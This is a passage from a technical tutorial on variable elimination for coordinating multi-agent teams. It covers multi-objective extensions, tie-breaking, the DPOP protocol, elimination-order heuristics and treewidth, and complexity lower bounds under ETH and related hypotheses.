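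$$\max_{a_i} \big[ R(a_{-i}) + S(a_i,a_{N(i)}) \big] = R(a_{-i}) + \max_{a_i} S(a_i,a_{N(i)}) = R(a_{-i}) + e_i(a_{N(i)}).$$

Maximising both sides over $a_{-i}$ shows that the problem without agent $i$ has the same maximum as the problem with it.

The rest is induction on the number of agents. With no agents left, $\mathcal{F}$ contains only constants and there is nothing to choose. The inductive hypothesis is that the algorithm finds an optimal joint action for every problem with $n-1$ agents. In a problem with $n$ agents, removing the first agent, $i$, leaves a problem with $n-1$, so by hypothesis the algorithm finds actions $a^*_{-i}$ that maximise $R + e_i$. Agent $i$ then plays its best response to its neighbours' part of $a^*_{-i}$, which makes $S$ equal to $e_i$. The complete joint action therefore attains the maximum of $R + e_i$, which is also the maximum of the original problem.

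Every elimination order gives the same maximum, because the maximum depends only on the function. Eliminating the four agents in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 produces different tables, with conditional payoffs of 4, 6, 5, 4, then 8, 9, 7, 11, and then 11, 13. The last comparison still gives 13, and the second pass still gives $(0,0,1,1)$. If several joint actions are tied for best, different orders may return different ones. Kok and Vlassis point out that the order does affect the running time, because it determines how many neighbours each agent has when it is eliminated.

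### Several objectives at once

The proof uses the maximum only to discard options, and it works because an option that is worse locally is still worse after the rest of the team's payoff is added. Other rules for discarding options also have this property. *Multi-Objective Variable Elimination for Collaborative Graphical Games* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2013) uses one for teams with several objectives, where each local payoff is a vector with one number per objective.

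*Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) gives the example of a mining company. Every morning the company sends one van of workers from each village to a nearby mine, and the mines yield different amounts of gold and silver. The company wants to maximize revenue, but prices change constantly and finding the best assignment takes time. It therefore computes in advance a set of assignments that includes a best one for every possible pair of prices.

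To find such a set, the algorithm stores a set of payoff vectors in each entry of a conditional payoff function, where ordinary elimination stores one number. When it removes an agent, it adds up the vectors in every possible way and throws out those that could not be best at any prices. Roijers and colleagues work through a chain of three agents, with payoffs in the form (gold, silver):

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
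|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1(a_1,a_2)$ | (4,1) | (0,0) | (1,2) | (3,6) |
| $u_2(a_2,a_3)$ | (3,1) | (1,3) | (0,0) | (1,1) |

We eliminate agent 3 first. If agent 2 plays 0, agent 3 can add (3,1) or (1,3). We keep both, because (3,1) is better when gold is expensive and (1,3) is better when silver is. If agent 2 plays 1, agent 3 can add (1,1) or (0,0). We keep only (1,1), because it is worth more at any prices.

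We eliminate agent 2 next. If agent 1 plays 0, the candidates are $(4,1)+(3,1) = (7,2)$, $(4,1)+(1,3) = (5,4)$ and $(0,0)+(1,1) = (1,1)$, and we discard $(1,1)$. If agent 1 plays 1, the candidates are $(4,3)$, $(2,5)$ and $(4,7)$, and we keep only $(4,7)$.

That leaves agent 1 with (7,2), (5,4) and (4,7). Let $w$ be the weight on gold and $1-w$ the weight on silver. The three vectors are worth $2+5w$, $4+w$ and $7-3w$, respectively. The vector (5,4) beats (7,2) only when $w < 0.5$ and beats (4,7) only when $w > 0.75$, so it is never the best and the algorithm discards it. The company's best joint action is $(0,0,0)$, worth (7,2), when $w$ is above 0.625, and $(1,1,1)$, worth (4,7), when it is below.

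The two remaining vectors form a convex coverage set, which contains a best vector for every choice of weights. A less drastic rule discards a vector only if a single other vector is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This rule keeps the Pareto front, which here includes (5,4). A company with contracts for 5 units of gold and 4 of silver would need that vector, since neither of the others fulfils both contracts. The right rule depends on how the team will value the totals. The convex coverage set is enough if the team will multiply the totals by prices and add the results.

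The team cannot apply a nonlinear valuation locally and then run ordinary elimination. Suppose it cares about the smaller of the two totals. Agent 3's options (3,1) and (1,3) then look equally good, because the smaller component of each is 1. After agents 1 and 2 add (4,1), the options become (7,2) and (5,4), whose smaller components are 2 and 4. The identity behind the proof fails for this valuation, so the algorithm has to keep the vectors during elimination and apply the valuation at the end.

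### What the extra objectives cost

The multi-objective algorithm fills in as many table entries as ordinary elimination does, but each entry requires pruning a set. Let $s_{\text{in}}$ be the number of vectors that go into the pruning step, $s_p$ the number on their Pareto front and $s_c$ the number in the convex set. Roijers and colleagues give the time for one pruning step as

$$O\big(s_{\text{in}}\, s_p + s_p\, P(s_c)\big),$$

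where $P$ is the polynomial running time of a linear program. The first term covers comparisons between pairs of vectors. The linear programs are necessary because pairwise comparisons cannot detect a vector such as (5,4), which loses only to two others in combination. In the worst case nothing can be pruned, and the sets grow as fast as the number of joint actions.

The sizes of the sets vary widely in practice. Roijers and colleagues tested random graphs with five objectives and three payoff functions for every two agents. With 10 agents, the convex set had 65 vectors on average and the Pareto set had 230. With 30 agents, the averages were 1,575 and 51,745. Computing the convex set was slower on small problems because of the linear programs. With 10 agents it took 238 milliseconds, compared with 33 for the Pareto set. With 28 agents it was about seven times faster, taking 228 seconds compared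 with 1,650. On mining problems with two objectives and 100 villages, where each agent interacts only with a few others nearby, the convex set took 5.9 seconds and the Pareto set took 21.

They also propose a method that uses ordinary elimination unchanged. It fixes a set of weights, uses them to turn every payoff vector into a single number, and solves the resulting problem. In the example, putting all the weight on gold gives (7,2), and putting it all on silver gives (4,7). Both vectors are worth 5.125 at $w = 0.625$, so a third vector could bring the largest improvement there. Another run with this weight finds nothing better, which proves that the set is complete after three runs. This method is faster than pruning inside the elimination when there are few objectives. It also gives the team a bound on its possible loss if it stops early.

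Rollón and Larrosa introduced the older Pareto version in 2006 as multi-objective bucket elimination, which the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) treats as another name for multi-objective variable elimination. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) extends the method to random payoffs, where the team cares about the expected utility of what it actually receives. Average payoffs are not enough to calculate this, so each entry holds a set of probability distributions over payoffs instead of vectors.

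### Ties

The four-agent example has a single best joint action, but ties are common when payoffs are round numbers or agents are interchangeable. If $Q_1(1,1)$ were 5 instead of 3, $(1,1,0,0)$ would also be worth 13, and agent 1 would find 13 for both of its actions.

If the agents communicate during the second pass, they can break ties in any way. Agent 1 picks one of its best actions, at random if need be, and tells the others. They choose their actions in response to that one, so all the agents end up in the same optimal joint action. For this reason, Kok and Vlassis let each agent break ties at random.

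A tie can lead the team to a suboptimal joint action if the agents cannot communicate and each one runs the whole algorithm by itself, carrying out only its own part of the answer. Suppose agents 1 and 2 break the tie in favour of $(0,0,1,1)$, while agents 3 and 4 break it in favour of $(1,1,0,0)$. The team then plays $(0,0,0,0)$, which is worth 8, or 5 less than the optimum, even though every agent computed an optimal joint action correctly.

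A shared tie-breaking rule prevents this. For example, the agents can agree beforehand to number the actions and take the lowest-numbered one in a tie. They must also use the same elimination order, since different orders can lead to different optimal joint actions even with the same rule. Rounding can also make agents break ties differently, because two computers that add the same numbers in a different sequence may get results that differ in the last digit.

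If agents run separate copies, each one also needs all the payoff tables and all the state variables those tables depend on. A traffic light would need data on the queues on every street in the city, including queues that don't affect its own payoffs.

### Agents that pass tables to one another

If the agents can communicate, none of them needs to know the whole problem. An agent about to be eliminated collects the functions that involve it, computes its conditional payoff function and sends this to a neighbour as a table. It keeps its best-response function and waits for its neighbours to choose their actions.

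Petcu and Faltings (2005) turned this into *DPOP* ("distributed pseudotree-optimization procedure"), a complete protocol for distributed constraint optimisation. A pseudotree arranges the agents in a tree so that any two agents that share a function lie on the same path down from the root. The agents can build one by a depth-first traversal. The root takes the first turn, and each agent passes the turn to a neighbour that has not had it yet, or back to its parent when there is none left.

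For the ring, a traversal from agent 1 visits 2, then 4, then 3. Agent 3 is at the bottom, and it also shares $Q_3$ with agent 1 at the top. The protocol then works as follows:

- Agent 3 maximises over its own action and sends agent 4 a table over $a_1$ and $a_4$, with the values 3, 4, 5, 3.
- Agent 4 adds $Q_2$, maximises over its own action and sends agent 2 a table over $a_1$ and $a_2$, with the values 9, 6, 8, 8.
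- Agent 2 adds $Q_1$, maximises and sends agent 1 the two values 13 and 11.
- Agent 1 chooses 0. The choices then travel back down the tree, and each agent adds its own before passing them on.

This is variable elimination in the order 3, 4, 2, 1. The table with values 9, 6, 8, 8 is the same as $e_3$ in the first calculation, because both result from eliminating agents 3 and 4. The earlier order, 4, 3, 2, 1, would have needed an extra communication link, because agent 3 would have had to send its table to agent 2, with which it shares no function. In a depth-first tree, every parent shares a function with each of its children, so the agents use only links already in the coordination graph.

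An agent has to know the functions it is part of, its parent and children in the tree, and which agents higher up share a function with it. It receives tables from its children, then uses the actions sent from agents higher up to look up its best response. Agent 3 never sees $Q_1$ or $Q_2$. Agents on different branches can work at the same time because they share no functions. An agent with several children waits for all their tables before adding them.

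The number of messages is small. With $n$ agents, $n-1$ tables travel up the tree, and at most one message per edge of the coordination graph travels down. But the tables can be large, because each needs an entry for every combination of actions by the agents higher up the tree that it depends on. In a ring of any length, though, no table covers more than two agents.

Petcu and Faltings compared DPOP with four versions of ADOPT, a distributed search algorithm, on small sensor allocation problems with 16 variables. DPOP needed 18 to 30 messages, while ADOPT needed 82 to 1,898. Counting messages favours DPOP somewhat because each of its messages carries more data, but its largest tables in these tests had only 64 values.

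They also used it to schedule meetings in an organisation with 200 agents and 101 meetings, where each agent had one variable for every meeting it attended. The agents found an optimal schedule with 610 messages. The largest previous experiment that Petcu and Faltings knew of had 33 agents and 12 meetings. The largest table covered six variables with eight time slots each, so it had $8^6$, or about 262,000, entries. In the smallest test, with 30 agents, the largest table had 512 entries. They note that many of the largest tables were probably never sent over the network, because they connected variables belonging to the same agent.

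### Waiting for the second pass

Messages have to travel from the leaves of the tree to the root and back, so the number of rounds is twice the height of the tree. For a ring of thirty agents, the depth-first tree is a single path with 29 links, so the team needs 58 rounds of communication to make one decision.

Until then, the team has no joint action. If time runs out while the agents are still passing tables up to the root, they have only best responses to actions that no agent has chosen yet. Even when the root knows that the maximum is 13, it knows only its own action.

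Roijers and colleagues use a variant that needs no second pass to look up the actions. They store each table entry with the actions that produced it, so the entry 7 in $e_4$ would be stored with $a_4 = 1$, and the final 13 with the whole joint action. However, the last agent still gets the joint action only at the end of the first pass, and in a distributed team it must then tell the others.

For robots or traffic lights that have to act at fixed moments, this can rule the method out even when the total computation is modest. Kok and Vlassis therefore recommend an anytime algorithm for such teams, which has a joint action ready whenever time runs out and improves it if there is more time. They propose max-plus, which, unlike variable elimination, is not guaranteed to find an exact answer on graphs with cycles.

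## Choosing the elimination order and predicting the cost

Removing an agent puts all its remaining neighbours in the scope of its conditional payoff function, so the coordination graph gains an edge between any two of them that weren't already connected. In the worked example, removing agent 4 from the ring connected agents 2 and 3. Graph theorists call these new edges fill edges. They give the agents removed later more neighbours, and therefore bigger tables.

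The induced width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when it is removed, counting fill edges. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest induced width that any order achieves. Bertelè and Brioschi introduced treewidth in 1972 under the name "dimension", and several graph theorists later rediscovered it.

The elimination order can enormously affect the size of the tables. In a star graph, one hub agent shares a payoff function with each of ten leaf agents, and there are no other edges. Suppose every agent has five actions. If the hub is eliminated first, its conditional payoff function needs an entry for each combination of the ten leaves' actions, or $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ entries. If the leaves are eliminated first, each produces a table of only five entries, because its only neighbour is the hub. The hub then adds up ten numbers for each of its actions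 and picks the action with the highest total. The first order has width 10 and the second has width 1.

### From width to cost

Suppose that $n$ agents have $k$ actions each, and that agent $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours when it is removed. Its conditional payoff function has $k^{d_i}$ entries. Each entry requires $k$ sums, one for each action of agent $i$. If the order has induced width $w$, the first pass therefore takes

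$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} k^{d_i+1} \;\le\; n\,k^{w+1}$$

sums, and no new table has more than $k^w$ entries. For a ring, the sum on the left is the $(n-2)k^3 + k^2 + k$ from the previous section (with $k$ in place of $m$).

A sum may add several numbers, but elimination uses up each function only once. With $r$ payoff functions at the start, it therefore looks up at most $(r+n)\,k^{w+1}$ numbers.

For the star, eliminating the leaves first takes 255 sums. Eliminating the hub first takes about 61 million, more than the 49 million joint actions, so a bad order can make elimination slower than trying every joint action.

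*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* counts 63 additions and comparisons for listing every combination in a ring of four variables with two values each, and 23 for elimination. The 63 includes all the comparisons, but the 23 appears to leave out those made while removing the first two variables. Including them brings the count for elimination to 31.

Running time grows linearly with the number of agents but exponentially with the width. A chain of 2,000 agents takes about a hundred times as long as a chain of 20, because both have width 1. Adding one more neighbour at the widest removal makes the largest table $k$ times as large.

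### Two ways of counting width

Authors count width differently, so using one source's width in another's formula can give a result that is wrong by a factor of $k$. Dechter counts neighbours, as the definition above does. Kok and Vlassis use the size of the largest clique (a set of agents that all share edges with each other) that forms during elimination. This clique includes the agent about to be eliminated, so their number is one higher. Robbel, Oliehoek and Kochenderfer (2015), in *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming*, use the size of the largest intermediate term. In their algorithm that term is the sum before the maximisation, so it also includes the agent about to be eliminated.

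A ring therefore has width 2 under the first definition and 3 under the others. The running time is the same, but it is written as $k^{w+1}$ if $w$ counts neighbours and $k^w$ if $w$ counts the whole clique. Some papers also use "induced width" and "treewidth" interchangeably, although induced width is a property of an elimination order and treewidth is a property of a graph.

### Trees, rings, grids and complete graphs

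The treewidths of some common graphs are easy to remember. The last column gives the size of the largest table for 100 agents with five actions each, under the best elimination order.

| Graph | Treewidth | An order that achieves it | Entries in the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | always remove an agent with one neighbour | 5 |
| Ring | 2 | any | 25 |
| $m$-by-$m$ grid | $m$ | row by row | 9,765,625 |
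| Complete graph | $n-1$ | any | about $1.6 \times 10^{69}$ |

A tree always has an agent with a single neighbour, and removing that agent leaves a smaller tree, so eliminating agents in this way adds no fill edges. Removing an agent from a ring joins its two neighbours and leaves a smaller ring. In a complete graph, the first agent removed has all the others as neighbours, so its table has one entry for each of their joint actions. A rule that no two robots may use the same resource produces a complete graph.

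The grid is the important case for traffic lights, sensors and anything else that covers an area. Suppose we eliminate the agents row by row, from left to right. Once the first row is gone, fill edges connect every pair of agents in the second row. The first agent in that row then has $m$ neighbours, because it is connected to the other $m-1$ agents in the row and to the agent below it. Eliminating it connects the agent below it to the rest of the row, so the next agent also has $m$ neighbours. The number stays at $m$ until the last row. Graph theorists have proved that no other order can keep the largest number of neighbours below $m$.

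For a 10-by-10 grid with five actions per agent, a table over ten neighbours takes up about 78 MB if each entry is an 8-byte number. With ten actions per agent, the table has $10^{10}$ entries and takes up 80 GB, because doubling the number of actions multiplies the table's size by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

The team must also store the best-response functions for the second pass. In the row-by-row order, 82 of the 100 agents have ten neighbours when they are eliminated. Even at one byte per entry, their best-response functions take up about 0.8 GB with five actions per agent and 820 GB with ten. Elimination requires about four billion sums with five actions and more than eight trillion with ten. At a billion sums per second, that takes four seconds with five actions and more than two hours with ten.

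Variable elimination takes much less computation on a long, narrow grid of 300 lights than on a square grid of 100. If the 300 lights stand in three rows of 100, the team can remove them column by column. Each light then has at most three neighbours when it is removed, so with ten actions per light the largest table has only 1,000 entries.

*A Scheme for Approximating Probabilistic Inference* (2013) describes elimination as unsuitable when the width is large because it needs too much memory. Memory is the limit for a problem that has to be solved only once, but a team that acts in real time usually runs out of time first. If the largest table may take up 16 GB, the width can be at most 30 with two actions per agent, 13 with five and 9 with ten. If 100 agents must decide within a second, at a billion sums per second, the formula for the number of sums limits the width to 22, 9 and 6.

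### Rules for choosing an order

Finding an order with the smallest possible width is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every graph. Trying every order is impractical even with twenty agents, which can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. In practice, people choose the next agent to eliminate by applying a simple rule to the current graph.

The min-degree rule, which Kok and Vlassis recommend and credit to Bertelè and Brioschi, works as follows:

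1. Count the neighbours of every remaining agent.
2. Remove the agent with the fewest, and join its neighbours to one another.
3. Repeat until no agents are left.

At each step, the min-fill rule removes the remaining agent with the fewest pairs of neighbours that do not yet share an edge, because removing that agent adds the fewest fill edges.

Both rules remove the leaves of a star first, but they can differ on a network of eight traffic lights on two ring roads. Lights 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand in that order around the outer road, and lights 5, 6, 7 and 8 around the inner one. Four radial roads join 1 to 5, 2 to 6, 3 to 7 and 4 to 8. Every light has three neighbours, and no two of those neighbours share an edge, so all eight lights tie under both rules for the first removal.

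Suppose that light 1 goes first. Its neighbours 2, 4 and 5 are now connected to one another and have four neighbours each. Lights 3, 6, 7 and 8 still have three each, so the min-degree rule can choose any of them. The min-fill rule can tell them apart. Removing 3, 6 or 8 would add two edges, because two of their neighbours became connected when light 1 left. Removing 7 would add three. Here is the whole run of the min-fill rule, with ties going to the light with the lowest number:

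| Light removed | Neighbours at that point | Fill edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 2–4, 2–5, 4–5 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 7 | 2–7, 4–7 |
| 6 | 2, 5, 7 | 5–7 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 7 | none |
| 4 | 5, 7, 8 | none |
| 5 | 7, 8 | none |
| 7 | 8 | none |
| 8 | none | none |

The width is 3. If the min-degree rule breaks ties at random, it chooses light 7 second in one run out of four. Each of the six remaining lights then has four neighbours, so the width is at least 4. With five actions per light, the largest table grows from 125 entries to 625, and the number of sums from 3,280 to 8,280. Both totals are small next to the 390,625 joint actions, but the same kind of mistake adds more work in a bigger graph. Either rule runs very quickly, so it makes sense to repeat it with different random tie-breaks and keep the best order.

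If agents have different numbers of actions, an agent's number of neighbours does not reliably predict how much computation is needed to eliminate it. A table over two neighbours with 100 actions each has 10,000 entries, while a table over five neighbours with two actions each has 32. A simple remedy is to eliminate the agent whose new table would be smallest.

### When a better order is worth looking for

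The width of any elimination order is an upper bound on the treewidth, and a lower bound on the treewidth limits how much a better order could reduce that width. In the two ring roads, every light has three neighbours, so eliminating any of them first gives a width of at least 3. The min-fill order has width 3 and is therefore optimal.

In general, the treewidth is at least the smallest number of neighbours that any agent has in the original graph. This bound is often weak. A 3-by-3 grid has treewidth 3, but its corners have only two neighbours. A procedure called minor-min-width improves the bound by shrinking the graph:

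1. Find the agent with the fewest neighbours and write down how many it has.
2. Merge it into whichever of its neighbours has the fewest neighbours. The merged agent keeps the edges of both.
3. Repeat until the graph is empty. The largest number written down is the lower bound.

Merging two connected agents never increases the treewidth, so a lower bound for any resulting graph also holds for the original. In the 3-by-3 grid, merging the four corners into their neighbours leaves five agents with at least three neighbours each. This raises the bound from 2 to 3, the grid's true treewidth. *Contraction and Treewidth* (Bodlaender et al., 2006) shows that finding the best bound of this kind is NP-complete, but that simple heuristics give good bounds on several graphs from real applications.

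A gap between the two bounds does not prove that a better order exists. In *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings*, Krone (2026) gives the example of a benchmark graph with 87 nodes and 406 edges, whose lower bound is 10 and upper bound is 13. If this were a team with five actions per agent, the largest table under the best order would take between 78 MB and 9.8 GB, so narrowing this range would be worthwhile. The treewidth is 13, so the simple rule had already found an optimal order, but an exact solver needed 39 to 55 seconds to prove it.

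How the upper and lower bounds compare with the available memory matters more than the gap between them. If the tables at the upper bound fit in memory and the running time is acceptable, the order is good enough. If the tables are too large even at the lower bound, no order will help, and the team needs another method or a different graph. Searching for a better order is worthwhile only when the limit lies between the two bounds.

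### How accurate the rules are

Bodlaender and Koster (2008), in *Treewidth Computations I. Upper Bounds*, survey many such rules and report that their widths often come close to the true treewidth. Krone measured this on 200 graphs from a 2017 competition for treewidth solvers, with 384 nodes on average:

| | Upper bound from a greedy order | Lower bound from minor-min-width |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.46 | 5.93 |
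| Largest error | 12 | 26 |
| Share exactly right | 21.5% | 10% |

The two bounds met on 20 of the 200 graphs, and on 77 they were at most 5 apart.

An average error of 2.46 matters because table size grows exponentially with the width. Two unnecessary neighbours make the largest table 25 times as big with five actions per agent, and 100 times as big with ten. The competition graphs are hard, however, with an average treewidth of 34. A table over 34 neighbours with two actions each has 17 billion entries, so elimination would be impractical on many of these graphs even with a perfect order. The errors are therefore a weaker guide to the sparse graphs on which a team would use elimination.

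### What exact solvers can do

Exact solvers find the treewidth and an order that achieves it. Krone's solver turns the problem into a logical formula. One true-or-false variable for each pair of nodes records which is eliminated first, and others record which edges exist during the elimination. The formula also requires that no node has more than $w$ neighbours when it is eliminated. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then determines whether an order of width at most $w$ exists. Repeating this for different values of $w$ finds the smallest one that works, which is the treewidth.

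Krone's best version first computes the upper and lower bounds and skips the search if they are equal. Otherwise, it looks for places to cut the graph into pieces that it can solve separately. For example, if two districts of a city share a single traffic light, the treewidth of the whole graph is the larger of the treewidths of the two districts, each including the shared light. The same holds if they share several lights that are all connected to one another.

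This version solved 28 of 34 standard benchmark graphs within ten minutes each on a desktop computer. The graphs have 11 to 128 nodes. Half of the 28 took less than a tenth of a second, and the slowest, with 67 nodes and treewidth 11, took about five to seven minutes, depending on the search strategy. The number of nodes predicts difficulty poorly. A graph with 109 nodes and treewidth 6 was among the fastest to solve, while a dense one with 25 nodes and 160 edges was unsolved after ten minutes.

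The method does much worse on the competition graphs. On 100 of them, with 48 to 3,706 nodes and a limit of five minutes, it solved only the few whose two bounds were equal. The two best solvers from the 2017 competition, which use algorithms designed specifically for treewidth, solved most of the 100 on the same computer, so either is a better starting point for a team with hundreds of agents. Some treewidth solvers are also useful when they do not finish. *The Parameter Report* (2025), which measures many properties of benchmark graphs, used heuristics for 85 graphs where exact algorithms had failed. For treewidth, it ran the winner of the 2017 competition, which keeps improving its answer until stopped, for 30 minutes per graph.

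Half an hour is far too long for a single decision, but the team needs to find its order only once.

### Checking the cost before running

The width depends only on which agents share functions, and not on the numbers in the tables. As Dechter notes, one can work it out by manipulating the graph alone. This makes it possible to predict the cost of elimination almost exactly without doing any of the maximisation:

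1. Draw the coordination graph, including any edges that come from hard constraints.
2. Simulate the min-fill rule on the graph. At each removal, multiply together the numbers of actions of the agent's current neighbours. This is the size of its table.
3. Multiply each table size by the agent's own number of actions, and add up the results. This is the total number of sums.
4. Compare the largest table with the available memory, and the total with the time available for one decision.
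5. If either is too large, repeat the simulation with other tie-breaks, compute a lower bound, and run an exact solver if the lower bound leaves room for improvement.

Free software covers most of these steps. NetworkX, a Python library, has functions for the min-degree and min-fill rules. D-Wave's *dwave_networkx.algorithms.elimination_ordering* module has *min_fill_heuristic*, which returns the elimination order and its width, and *minor_min_width*, which computes the lower bound.

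The simulation also shows which removals require the most computation. *Treewidth-Aware Gate Cut Selection for Reducing Transpilation Overhead on Superconducting Quantum Devices* (Ebi, Nishio and Satoh, 2026) uses a min-fill run to find the interactions in a quantum circuit that contribute most to the width, then selects one of them to cut. The designer of a team can similarly check which payoff functions cause the widest removals. If only one or two are responsible, it may be worth asking whether the value function needs those terms.

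A team that passes the check can use the same order in every state that has the same graph. It can also work out the scope of every table in advance, so only the numbers in the tables change from one decision to the next. If a payoff function is all zeros in some state, the order still works, because removing edges never increases its width. The designer should repeat the check whenever the graph gains an edge, because that can increase the width.

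Dechter recommends processing variables with known values first, because removing them adds no edges between their neighbours. For example, if a light breaks down and stays on N, the team can put N into each of the light's tables separately. In the star, if the hub's action is already known, removing the hub first disconnects the ten leaves, so each can choose its best action alone.

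## When low treewidth is necessary and what other structure helps

Variable elimination takes time exponential in the induced width. Until October 2026, the main evidence that no exact algorithm could do much better came from two hypotheses about logical formulas, both of which are now known to be false. The theorems that relied on them still show where the difficulty comes from, and one of the most important results depends on a different assumption that is still open.

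### Two hypotheses about logical formulas

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of values for $n$ true-or-false variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_5$ is true", that must all hold. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. In 3-SAT, no clause has more than three parts.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) states that as the permitted clause length grows, the best possible running time approaches $2^n$, which is roughly the time needed to try every assignment.

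Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs in October 2026 that ETH is false, and Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed a month later. SETH is also false, because it implies ETH. The new algorithms have no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

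### Max Cut and colouring as team problems

The Max Cut problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. As a team problem, each node is an agent with two actions, and each pair of neighbours earns 1 if their actions differ. With a good order, the number of steps elimination takes is $2^w$ times a polynomial in the number of agents, where $w$ is the treewidth. In $q$-colouring, each agent picks one of $q$ colours and neighbours must pick different colours. The number of steps is then $q^w$ times a polynomial.

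Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh (2010), in *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal*, proved that if some algorithm solved Max Cut in $(2-\varepsilon)^w$ steps times a polynomial, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, another would solve SAT in $(2-\delta)^n$ steps times a polynomial, for some $\delta > 0$. The same holds for colouring with base $q-\varepsilon$, for every $q \ge 3$. Under SETH, therefore, no algorithm could have a base below the number of actions.

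The proof for Max Cut turns a formula into a team of agents. One agent is the reference, and each variable gets an agent whose action differs from the reference agent's if the variable is true. Each clause gets a ring with an odd number of agents, including the reference agent. Neighbours on the ring earn a large payoff for choosing different actions, but because the ring is odd, at least one pair of neighbours must match.

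The agent for each variable in the clause is also linked to two neighbouring agents on the ring, and earns 1 for differing from each. If those two agents differ from each other, the variable's agent earns 1 whichever action it takes. If they are the pair that matches, it earns 2 when the variable has the value that makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise. The team can therefore earn one extra point per clause only if the clause is true. For a formula with three variables and one clause containing all three, the ring has 13 agents and a payoff of 9 per differing pair. The best total is $12 \times 9 + 4 = 112$ if the clause is true and 111 if it is false.

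The final graph has width $w$ at most $n+5$, however many clauses there are. An algorithm that solved Max Cut in $1.9^w$ steps would therefore solve SAT in $1.9^n$ steps, apart from polynomial factors.

### After the refutation

These proofs are still correct, but they show only that a faster algorithm for Max Cut would give a faster one for SAT, not the reverse. Marx (2021), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, argued that such a result is useful even to people who doubt its assumption, because they know they must disprove the assumption before they can improve the algorithm. That obstacle no longer exists for results that need ETH.

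The refutation does not directly settle whether a smaller base is possible for Max Cut and colouring. The results for these problems need only the assumption that SAT with clauses of any length takes about $2^n$ steps, while OpenAI's algorithm is for formulas with a fixed limit on clause length.

It does show that an algorithm can in principle beat elimination on some graphs. To colour $n$ agents with $q$ colours, we can write a formula with $qn$ variables, one for each agent and colour. Clauses of length $q$ require each agent to have a colour, and clauses of length 2 forbid neighbours from sharing one. The new algorithms solve such formulas in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where $o(n)$ is a quantity that grows more slowly than $n$. In certain sparse graphs called expanders, each agent has three neighbours but the width $w$ grows in proportion to $n$, so $q^w$ eventually becomes larger than $2^{o(n)}$.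 On a long, narrow graph, $w$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, so elimination remains faster. The new algorithms make no difference for any team that a computer could store.

### What the graph alone can guarantee

A theorem by the computer scientist Martin Grohe, which does not depend on ETH, concerns constraint satisfaction, where an assignment must satisfy every constraint and there is nothing to maximise. Such a problem becomes payoff maximisation if each constraint is given a table with 0 for every allowed combination and −1 for every forbidden one. The maximum total is 0 if some assignment satisfies all the constraints, and negative otherwise. Any method that always finds the best joint action can therefore solve constraint satisfaction, so maximising payoffs is at least as hard.

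*Tractable hypergraph properties for constraint satisfaction and conjunctive queries* (Marx, 2009) states the theorem for classes of graphs, such as all trees or all grids. When the scopes have bounded size, an algorithm can solve every constraint problem on the graphs of a class in polynomial time if and only if the treewidth is bounded over the class, so no other property of the graph alone is enough.

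The "only if" part assumes that FPT ≠ W[1], a standard hypothesis about problems with a small parameter. For example, suppose $k$ robots must each choose one of $N$ sites so that every two chosen sites are within radio range. Every pair of robots shares a constraint, so the graph is complete, and elimination takes about $N^k$ steps. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves this in $f(k)\,N^c$ steps, for any function $f$ and any constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $k$. It is weaker than ETH, so it could be true even if ETH is false.

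With only two actions per agent, elimination is still polynomial even when the width grows as $\log_2 n$, because the tables have at most $2^{\log_2 n} = n$ entries. Grohe's theorem, however, allows the number of actions to grow as well, as in the robot example.

The limit on scope size also matters. If a single payoff function covers the whole team, the treewidth is $n-1$, but the team can pick the largest entry in the table in time proportional to the table's size, which is already exponential in $n$. For unlimited scopes, Marx replaces treewidth with submodular width.

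Marx also proved a sharper bound under ETH. Let $\|I\|$ be the size of the problem with all its tables written out. Elimination takes $\|I\|^{O(w)}$ steps. If ETH held, no algorithm could solve all the problems on a class of graphs of unbounded width in

$$f(G)\,\|I\|^{o(w/\log w)}$$

steps, where $f(G)$ is any function of the graph. The exponent could then be smaller than elimination's by a factor of at most order $\log w$. Marx conjectured that even this saving is impossible. With ETH refuted, the theorem no longer rules out a smaller exponent, though it does not provide an algorithm that achieves one.

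*Can You Link Up With Treewidth?* (Curticapean, Döring and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof. It starts from the problem of colouring $n$ nodes with three colours and divides the nodes among the agents, so that each of an agent's actions is a colouring of all its nodes. With 40 nodes and four agents, each agent has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ actions. If two connected nodes belong to agents that are not neighbours, the agents on a path between them must pass the colour along.

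The linkage capacity of the graph measures how many such paths it can carry at once without overloading any agent. A graph of treewidth $w$ has a capacity of at least order $w/\log w$, which recovers Marx's bound. If the average agent has $d$ neighbours, the capacity is at least of order $d$, so the bound for dense graphs doesn't have the $1/\log w$ factor. These bounds also assume ETH.

### Payoffs that are easy on any graph

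All these theorems are about algorithms that must handle every possible payoff on a class of graphs, so particular payoffs can still be easy. For example, if each agent has two actions and neighbours earn a bonus for choosing the same one, a minimum cut finds the best joint action in polynomial time, whatever the treewidth.

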